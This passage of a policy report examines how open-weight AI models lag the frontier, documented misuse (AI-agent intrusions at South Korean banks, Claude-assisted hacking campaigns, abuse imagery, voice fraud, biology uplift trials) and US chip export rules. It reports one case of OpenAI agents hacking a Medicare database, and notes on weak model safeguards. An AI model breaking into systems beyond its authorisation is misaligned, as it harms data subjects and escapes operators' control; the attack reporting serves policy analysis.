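| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics and lost most of it elsewhere. It scored 33.8% on the science test, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four choices. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

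Distillation alone cannot fully teach a model to reason. That usually also takes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the developer's software rewards it for successes. A developer trying to catch up has to build its own practice problems and pay for the computing, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3. Post-training methods like these matter for regulation because they can raise a model's abilities long after its base model is finished, and a skilled outsider with the weights and enough money can use them too.

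Better training methods and smaller budgets have also put strong open-weight models outside laws that depend on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that four such models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the general index than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by a speculative estimate. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison overstates Kimi's advantage. But gpt-oss-120b beat the original GPT-4 by about 15 points with less than a quarter of the training compute.

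### Reaching home computers

The open-weight models that trail the frontier by half a year don't fit on a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and at two bytes each they fill about 1.5 terabytes, while a good gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, and GLM-5.3's download page lists 37 quantised versions. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would fill more than 375 gigabytes. Most users therefore run it on rented servers or pay another company to host it.

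Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' performance within a year, which is faster than Toner's rule of thumb of a couple of years. But the result is more than a year old and is about test scores, and the distilled Qwen models show that a small model can do well on some tests even after losing most of its teacher's specialist knowledge.

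Attackers can rent hardware, so the time until a model fits on a gaming card affects how easily their use can be monitored more than whether they can use the model. A company that rents out servers can ask customers for identification and respond to police requests, but it can't see what someone does with a model at home.

### Why the gap may widen

The main reason to expect the gap to widen is computing power. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and weak domestic chip production limit their Chinese rivals. Ho thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly constant because the computing gap has, and that it is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. He quotes Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Leading companies can also run more copies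 of their best models to speed up their own research. If that becomes a large advantage, their lead could grow even if their share of the world's chips did not.

There is some evidence that progress at the frontier has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed OpenAI's published record of how well its base models predicted the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The MIT researchers' argument that low-budget developers will nearly catch up assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. If OpenAI's gains come from methods that it keeps secret, other developers will not benefit until they discover or copy them. These figures cover only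 one company, though, and GLM-5.3 improved a great deal without a new base model.

Leaders can also widen the gap by keeping their best models private or limiting them to selected customers, since followers can't distil a model without access to it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview this way, but Z.ai still matched the model's ability to build exploits within months, which suggests that restricting access slows followers without stopping them.

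The open-weight gap could also widen simply because followers stop publishing weights. Ho notes that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases in early 2026 and that Meta had wavered on whether to keep its models open. Publishing a model's weights earns little directly. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a Bloomberg analyst called the company's finances "completely unsustainable". If the few companies behind the best open-weight models stopped releasing weights, the lag could double even if their ability to build models didn't change.

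### What half a year means for each position

These measurements partly support the case for concentrating on the frontier. New abilities did appear first in the leading companies' models, so governments that watch those companies will get a warning. But the warning is only half a year, much shorter than the two years their economic model suggests. Governments could lengthen it by requiring developers to report a dangerous ability when they find it in private testing instead of when they release the model.

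Supporters of restrictions on models behind the frontier can cite Kimi K3 as evidence that testing before the weights are published is feasible. Moonshot opened the model to customers 11 days before the date it had promised to release the weights, and the British and American testers published their results within a week. But regulators would need to repeat such tests. By August, post-training had more than doubled GLM-5.2's score at building exploits, so a regulator that cleared the model in June would have had to test it again.

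American companies could also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. If distillation saves a follower two-thirds of its computing, and the cost of matching a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then preventing it entirely would add about a year to the lag. A year is probably the upper limit, because followers can collect outputs through false accounts and have other ways to catch up. Stricter checks would also burden honest customers.

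The short lag makes an early start more important to Toner's position. Half a year was enough for Mozilla but is probably too short for many hospitals. If defences take three years to build, as in the earlier example, a government that waits until an ability appears at the frontier will have done about a sixth of the work by the time an open-weight model has it too. Defenders would have to start when forecasters first expect the ability, and accept that some forecasts will be wrong.

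These measurements don't cover help with making a pathogen, the danger for which an extra year would matter most. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Small models score poorly on graduate-level science, which suggests that expert biological help might take longer than programming help to reach home computers. However, the large open-weight models are probably only months behind in biology too.

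## Which models people misuse

An open-weight model can now match the best closed models from about six months earlier, but criminals do not always need a model that good. Hackers have used both leading closed models and cheaper Chinese ones, while people who make sexual abuse imagery mostly use small models that run on a home computer. Often nobody knows which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports that investigators had identified the attackers in two of 18 suspected overseas hacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024.

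### The South Korean bank breaches

The best-documented misuse of models behind the frontier is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms in late September and early October 2026. On 6 October, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported at least seven affected institutions and 68,000 people. On 14 October, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) put the count at 16 firms. The head of the financial watchdog was still using about the same totals on 19 October (The Korea Herald, *FSS chief vows stronger cybersecurity after data breaches*, 2026). The thieves took names, phone numbers and some national identity numbers. They also got some customers' incomes and loan limits, which would help a scammer make a convincing call about a loan. Regulators found no sign that account or card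 numbers had leaked.

Most of what is public about the tools comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a report by the American security company CrowdStrike. The attacker had left folders open on the attack servers, so CrowdStrike could read the settings and chat logs. It learned from them that the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program for penetration testing, which means staging mock attacks to find weak points before real attackers do. ARTEX connects a language model to hacking tools, and the model chooses each step based on the results of the last. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used xAI's Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that had matched Mythos Preview on one exploit test.

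The attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code also works with other companies' models, so it is unclear whether the attacker also used a Claude model. Coker writes that the attacker asked Claude where to sell the stolen data, but another model may have answered through the same tool. It is also unclear whether the attacker downloaded the Chinese models or paid a company to host them.

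The thefts, the ARTEX server and the choice of models are well established, but the attacker's identity is not. CrowdStrike has only "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, according to *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026). In one chat the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old from Guangdong, but had earlier given a birth date that would make the person 19. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Reuters rang a phone number from the report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about it. Police could not yet tell whether they were looking for one person or a group, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Regulators were still investigating whether the same hackers had attacked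 all 16 firms, so CrowdStrike's findings may explain only some of the breaches.

Weak defences probably mattered more than the choice of model. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes how the attackers probed systems for employees, contractors and loan agents and left the banks' core networks alone. They probably also tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches. *Shinhan Bank hit by data breach affecting 25,000 customers* (Lee, 2026) reports that the intruder got around the bank's login check. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found basic failings at 130, such as missing security updates or nobody watching for intruders at night.

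The number of people affected also varied widely from bank to bank. Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 and Shinhan 25,000, together nearly all of the early total. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected attempts but found no leak. If the same attacker used the same models against all of these banks, the difference must lie mostly in the banks' systems, but nobody has shown that the attacker tried equally hard everywhere.

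The AI tools probably made the attacks faster and more numerous. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, who thinks human hackers would have needed weeks or months for a campaign on this scale. Faster attacks raise the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula, and a cheap model suits this because each failure costs little. The damage was still small by local standards, since a breach at the online retailer Coupang the year before had affected 33 million people.

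These facts are a stronger argument for preparing, as Toner advises, than for banning strong models, because ordinary security work would have closed many of the openings. But South Korean regulators had asked for that work repeatedly, including after a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025, and nearly a quarter of the inspected firms still hadn't done it. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent about $92 million on information security in 2025. The government is now considering looser rules on separating banks' networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI services to defend themselves.

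ARTEX turned up again within weeks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying campaign that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group, which CrowdStrike links to China, targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). From one server, it attacked targets in at least 14 countries in 11 days and gained deep access to two Latin American foreign ministries. No government or victim has publicly confirmed this account. If it is right, a capable spying group that could presumably have got access to a better model found DeepSeek good enough for much of the work.

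### Attacks with leading closed models

Other attackers have used some of the best models available. In August 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Three months later, the company reported that the Chinese state-sponsored group mentioned earlier had built a hacking system around the same tool. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

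Even these attackers relied largely on existing methods. The Chinese group mostly had Claude operate publicly available hacking tools, much as ARTEX does with DeepSeek. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses similarly concluded that its own customers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models.

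Amazon's security team described a case much like the Korean one in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker got in through control pages exposed to the internet and weak passwords with no second login step, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software, and usually moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones. So the results looked alike whether the attacker used a leading American service or a cheap Chinese model.

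The ability to build new exploits, on which Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 scored so highly, had little to do with these cases. A stronger model should matter more against targets that have done the basic security work, so cases like these may be a poor guide to attacks on a well-run power grid. Most AI-made malware seen so far is also poor. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that few criminals yet had the skill to use language models to expand their attacks as much as they wanted.

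Some hackers use much smaller models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to write its commands as the malware ran. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. Alibaba had released the model eight months earlier, when it was already far from the best available. The South Korean security company Genians has also found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, experimented with models on its own computers.

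Leading models have also broken into systems without any criminal involvement. Smalley reports that Australian officials found OpenAI's own agents had hacked a Medicare database holding data on most of the population. Such an accident supports close oversight of frontier developers, regardless of which models criminals prefer.

### What the companies can see

Published cases overstate the share of criminals who use hosted models, because a company can see and report misuse only of the models it hosts. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, half with hosted models and half with downloaded ones. If the hosts catch and report a fifth of the first group, and investigators catch 1% of the second, the public hears of 100 cases with hosted models and five with downloaded ones.

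Both ARTEX cases became public because the attackers left their servers exposed. More careful attackers would have left less evidence, so the known attackers who use open-weight models are probably less careful than average. Security companies also have a commercial interest in reporting threats, although CrowdStrike's account of the Korean attacks fits the traces of ARTEX that local investigators found.

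Monitoring by hosts can also push people towards models that nobody monitors. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user later came back for help editing progress reports. Axios found discussions on Russian-language forums of how easily GLM-5.2's safeguards gave way soon after its release. These are evidence of criminal interest, but not of successful attacks.

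### Sexual abuse imagery

Old and small models are the main tools for making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-made images in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. The charity said offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. It found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. A rise that large must be mostly real, though the figures count only what analysts found and can be affected by changes in how they search.

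Stable Diffusion, which anyone has been able to download since August 2022, is the image generator most often connected with this material. Its weights fill a few gigabytes. The developers reported about 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips, or at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixtieth of Europe's upper threshold. Offenders retrain such models on pictures of real victims, and they can do the same with newer downloadable video models. Offenders moved from still images to realistic video as newer models appeared, so this harm follows advances in the best downloadable models after a delay.

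The earliest well-known "undressing" app, DeepNude, was even simpler. Its maker adapted a small image-editing model in 2019, according to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND. The maker withdrew the app, but copies still circulate and contribute to sexual blackmail.

Closed models can cause the same harm when their safeguards are weak. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. After governments protested, X restricted the feature. Nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's hard drives, so the police have to look for the images and the people who make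 them.

### Fraud and cloned voices

Fraud is hard to attribute to any model, because a victim who hears a relative's cloned voice on the phone can't tell which software made it. The FBI's complaint centre received about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of nearly $900 million out of roughly $21 billion for all internet crime. Many victims never realise that AI was involved, and others may blame AI wrongly, so the true figures could be much higher or somewhat lower.

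Larger figures often measure something other than AI misuse. Puri cites the $2.9 billion that Americans lost in 2023 to email scams in which a criminal poses as a company's boss or supplier. Those scams existed before chatbots, and the sum covers all of them, whether or not they involved AI. Puri also cites a survey by McAfee, which sells security software, in which a quarter of American adults had encountered an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The survey result is a reason to take the problem seriously but a poor measure of its size.

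The known cases mostly involve modest tools. In January 2024 a political consultant paid a magician to clone President Biden's voice for calls telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The magician used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, and said it took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. The same month, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. Nobody has publicly identified the software used. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone's voice without permission.

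ElevenLabs' models are closed, but they are far below the compute thresholds in laws on catastrophic risk. A rule requiring voice services to check consent would cover the New Hampshire case, regardless of the model's size. It would not cover a criminal using a downloaded voice model, so banks and families would have to rely on precautions such as calling back on a known number.

### How little computing a campaign needs

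Puri's paper tests whether limits on computing power could stop harms like these. It covers models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which fit on a good gaming graphics card once quantised.

Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 downloadable models on six standard tests and averaged each model's scores. He then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have trained their models for the tests, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

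In the second part, Puri estimated how much computing a harmful campaign needs. He broke historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes into tasks, such as writing a post or generating a picture. He ran the tasks with small models on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured how much computing they took. Because the details of a campaign are uncertain, he repeated the calculation many times with different message lengths, image sizes and models.

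Nearly all the campaigns could run on a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip, neither of which is subject to export controls. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for even the highest estimates. Simple arithmetic supports this for text. In one of the historical cases, a network of fake accounts posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 messages take five million tokens, which a home computer writing 30 tokens a second would finish in about two days.

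Puri also measured the computing used for ordinary work, including speech transcription, spam filtering, and predicting the shapes of proteins for medical research. Each job needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, and one academic experiment used enough to make hundreds of millions of fake items. A government that tightened limits on computing would therefore block this legitimate work before it stopped the fraud.

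The paper shows that computing isn't the obstacle, but not that the campaigns would work. Puri writes that it is "not totally proven" that models this small can carry them out, though he expects they soon will be able to. As evidence, he cites experiments in which people could tell real faces or voices from ones made by small models only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In another experiment, a model with seven billion weights was as persuasive on politics as many larger ones. But persuading a volunteer in an experiment is much easier than reaching and persuading voters. A campaign that posted as many messages as the Brexit network also wouldn't necessarily have the same influence, and that network's influence was itself uncertain.

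### Biology

Biology has no comparable public record of attacks, so the evidence comes from studies of what the tools and their users can do. Some of these tools are specialised models trained on protein or DNA data, which can need far less compute than Europe's upper threshold, as AlphaFold did. The 2023 Biden order, since revoked, tried to allow for this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

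RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* in 2025. They found more than 1,100 tools, assessed 57 of the most advanced and placed 13 in the group that most urgently needed action. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could get the code, data and trained model. The ratings reflect what someone could do with a tool, and nobody has tied any of the 13 to an attack. Using them well also takes expert knowledge and a laboratory, so for now they probably help trained scientists much more than novices. That would mean fewer possible attackers, but more capable ones.

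The other group is general chatbots, which might teach a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers at the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time. The participants spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks that modelled parts of a difficult virology procedure. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the models multiplied the probability of success by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

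Tests on paper have produced much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that beginners with language models answered about four times as accurately as beginners with only the internet. The assisted beginners beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly nine in ten participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Together the two studies suggest that in 2025 a lack of practical laboratory skill was still a serious barrier, which advice from language models did not remove.

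The laboratory result is now evidence about models behind the frontier. By April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, which OpenAI released as the trial was ending. If general scores are a fair guide to biology, anyone can now download a model that would help a beginner roughly as much as the models in that trial did. Measuring how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a beginner would take a new trial, and its results would apply to open-weight models too within months.

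### Which of these harms a frontier rule would reach

In the table, "reach" means that a rule covering only frontier models would place duties on the model's developer, assuming the developer is in a country that enforces the rule.

| Harm | Models used, on present evidence | Would a frontier-only rule reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at poorly defended organisations | Leading closed models such as Claude, and cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Partly; attackers can switch to cheaper models |
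| Break-ins that need new exploits | Few public cases; the ability appeared first in Mythos Preview and then in GLM-5.3 | Yes at first, for about five months in this case |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Small downloadable image and video models, and sometimes hosted services such as Grok | Hardly at all |
| Fraud and cloned voices | Usually unknown; the identified tools include small commercial voice services | Hardly at all |
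| Mass-produced fake posts | Many kinds of model; small ones need very little computing | Hardly at all |
| Biological design with specialised tools | No public attack; the tools of most concern are often open and need little compute | No, unless it has a separate biological threshold |
| Laboratory help for novices | No public attack; trials used the leading general models of 2025 | Yes at first, until open-weight models give the same help |

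## Whether large numbers of older chips make up for their weakness

By Puri's estimate, ten Nvidia V100 chips from 2017 are enough for a fraud or disinformation campaign. Training a leading model, or running millions of AI agents, takes vastly more computing. For jobs of that size, limits on the best chips work only if a buyer can't make up the difference by using more of the weaker ones. The basic sum is:

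useful computing = number of chips × performance of each × share of that performance the chips deliver in practice

Ten chips, each with a tenth of a good chip's performance, match it in theory. In practice, the share of their combined performance actually achieved usually falls as the number of chips rises, and how far it falls depends on the job.

Replacing newer chips with a larger number of older ones works least well for training. Each chip works on its own part of the problem, and then all of them exchange results before any can start the next step. Every chip therefore waits for the slowest one, and a larger group spends more of its time exchanging results. More chips also mean more frequent breakdowns. Suppose a developer replaces 15,000 H100s with 100,000 chips that each have 15% of the performance. If each chip breaks down once in 50,000 hours on average (a rate chosen for illustration),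 the cluster has a failure about every half hour instead of every three hours. Each failure can send the run back to its last saved copy. The larger cluster also needs more cables, switches and electricity.

Large numbers of weak chips are much better suited to inference than to training, because chips answering different customers' questions needn't communicate. A big model may still need several chips to hold one copy. GLM-5.3, at one byte per weight, would fill ten H100s. But a company can serve more customers by adding another group of ten, and a broken chip interrupts only its own group. A model also gives equally good answers on an old chip, though more slowly or at a higher cost. So the owner of many weak chips might struggle to train a leading model but still be able to run an enormous number of agents with somebody else's.

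### How American export rules rate a chip

US rules rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by the bits makes ratings at different bit lengths comparable, since many chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

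The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

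The density test is aimed at buyers who would use weaker chips in bulk. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole H100, whose silicon covers 814 square millimetres, giving a density of about 19.4. The 2023 rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covers the quarters too. A chip made with an older process packs less performance into each square millimetre, so it can pass the test. The rule still rates one chip at a time and doesn't limit how many a buyer can order.

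Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used the H100's silicon with most of its arithmetic ability disabled. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The rule's lower band began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 was just below both the 2,400 TPP limit and the 3.2 density limit.

### Why the H20 beats its rating

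By TPP, one H100 equals about 6.7 H20s. The rating leaves out memory, though, and memory often limits inference.

A model answers a question in two stages. It first reads the prompt, which it can do many words at a time, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can fetch per second. The H20 has a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100 has 3.35 and the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, has 4.8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

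For a model with 50 billion one-byte weights, reading a token takes about 100 billion operations, two per weight, and writing one requires fetching all 50 gigabytes of weights. The table shows the shortest possible times for an agent to read 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and write 1,000. For the two versions of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, it uses Epoch AI's performance figures.

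| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 31.3 | 41.3 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 33.8 | 12.5 | 46.3 |

On this job, one H100 does the work of about 2.3 H20s, although its rating is 6.7 times the H20's. With a short prompt, the H20 would finish first. The Ascend 950DT has half the H100's rating but takes only an eighth longer than the H100.

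The example makes chips with weak arithmetic look better than they are in one respect. A company with many customers processes their requests together, so reading the weights from memory once produces a token for each request. This saves memory bandwidth and makes arithmetic speed matter more. For most uses, the H20's disadvantage at inference therefore lies somewhere between the two ratios, depending on how long the prompts are and how busy the service is.

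Huawei has designed its products around the same split. It is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that most leading AI chips use. Epoch AI infers that Huawei therefore intended the 950PR for reading prompts and gave it slower, more plentiful memory, and kept its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers.

### Two ideas of a lead

Until 2022, American export policy mostly aimed to keep rivals a couple of generations behind, an approach officials called a sliding scale. As the best chips improved, officials came to consider older ones safe to sell, so the policy targeted frontier hardware. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this approach for advanced logic and memory chips. He argued that the United States must instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

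The two doctrines lead to opposite conclusions about an old chip. Under the sliding scale, the chip matters only if it is good enough to put the buyer level with the leader. Under the doctrine of keeping the largest possible lead, every chip the rival gains reduces that lead, and a million mediocre chips can reduce it more than ten thousand excellent ones.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited sales of the H200, a chip from the generation before Nvidia's best, would cut that advantage to between 6.7 times and little more than parity. The range is wide because nobody knows how many H200s China would buy, or how soon American companies will learn to use a faster number format that only the newest chips support.

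Being a generation behind is also less of a handicap than it sounds. The Institute for Progress found that Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems deliver about the same performance per dollar as the H200 on many inference jobs, and up to five times as much on the jobs that suit Blackwell best, though Nvidia has advertised them as 30 times better at inference. It estimated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as the American ones for about 50% more money. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in the world still mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

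### From the H20 to the H200

American policy has swung between the two doctrines since early 2025. That April, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, so officials had noticed that the TPP rating misses these features. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20.

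Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden tracking or shut-off functions, and the company denied that it did. The Institute for Progress notes that regulators had banned imports of the chip by December.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. The H200's TPP is almost ten times the level at which the 2023 rule begins to cover dense chips. Under conditions the Commerce Department published in January 2026, officials may approve chips case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 meets these limits, but Nvidia's B200 does not, because its bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second. A seller also has to show that its shipments of a chip to China don't exceed half of what it sells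 to American customers.

That last condition does limit the number of chips, but the limit is generous. If American customers bought two million H200s, Chinese customers could buy a million, which would provide more computing power than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

American policy had moved back towards the sliding scale, but as of about May 2026 the Chinese government was keeping H200s out, and none had reached a Chinese data centre. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies had ordered the chips and Nvidia had licences to ship them, but the two governments' conditions contradicted each other. The US government required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre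 market and assumed no revenue from it.

### The sellers' argument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that refusing to sell hurts the United States in the long run. Programmers who learn on Nvidia chips write software for them, which makes it expensive for their employers to switch. Sales also pay for Nvidia's research. If the United States withholds the chips, Chinese companies have to make Huawei's chips work, and they may later sell the result to the rest of the world. Huang told an interviewer that the controls had "already largely backfired". The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that he called a shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended H20 sales more bluntly, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.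 Republican committee chairmen later accused Beijing of trying to do the same to American companies with cheap AI models.

Huang has a financial interest, but part of his argument is sound. Epoch AI describes how a shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to optimise their models for Huawei chips, which exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Nvidia built much of its software lead this way. For Huawei the process has only begun, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

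The usual reply is that China can't make enough AI chips to meet its own demand, so an imported chip adds to the country's total instead of replacing a Huawei one. The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Sales also wouldn't make China much more dependent on American chips if Beijing keeps reserving customers for domestic companies, as it did when it turned away the H20. Huawei is also a less immediate threat abroad than the sellers suggest. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September the company put off its overseas launch because it couldn't meet demand at home.

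The reply is the stronger argument for the next two or three years, while the shortage lasts. After that, the sellers could prove right about software. Nobody will know how much the controls contributed, because Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

### What China can run today

Evidence from China is the best available test of whether more chips can make up for weaker ones, because Huawei has pursued that strategy openly. Huawei already links 384 chips at full speed, compared with Nvidia's 72, and it planned to link up to 8,192 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers linking chips the area where Huawei competes best. But at 8,192 chips Huawei can no longer give every pair a fast connection, so performance depends on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

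Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the largest Chinese data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

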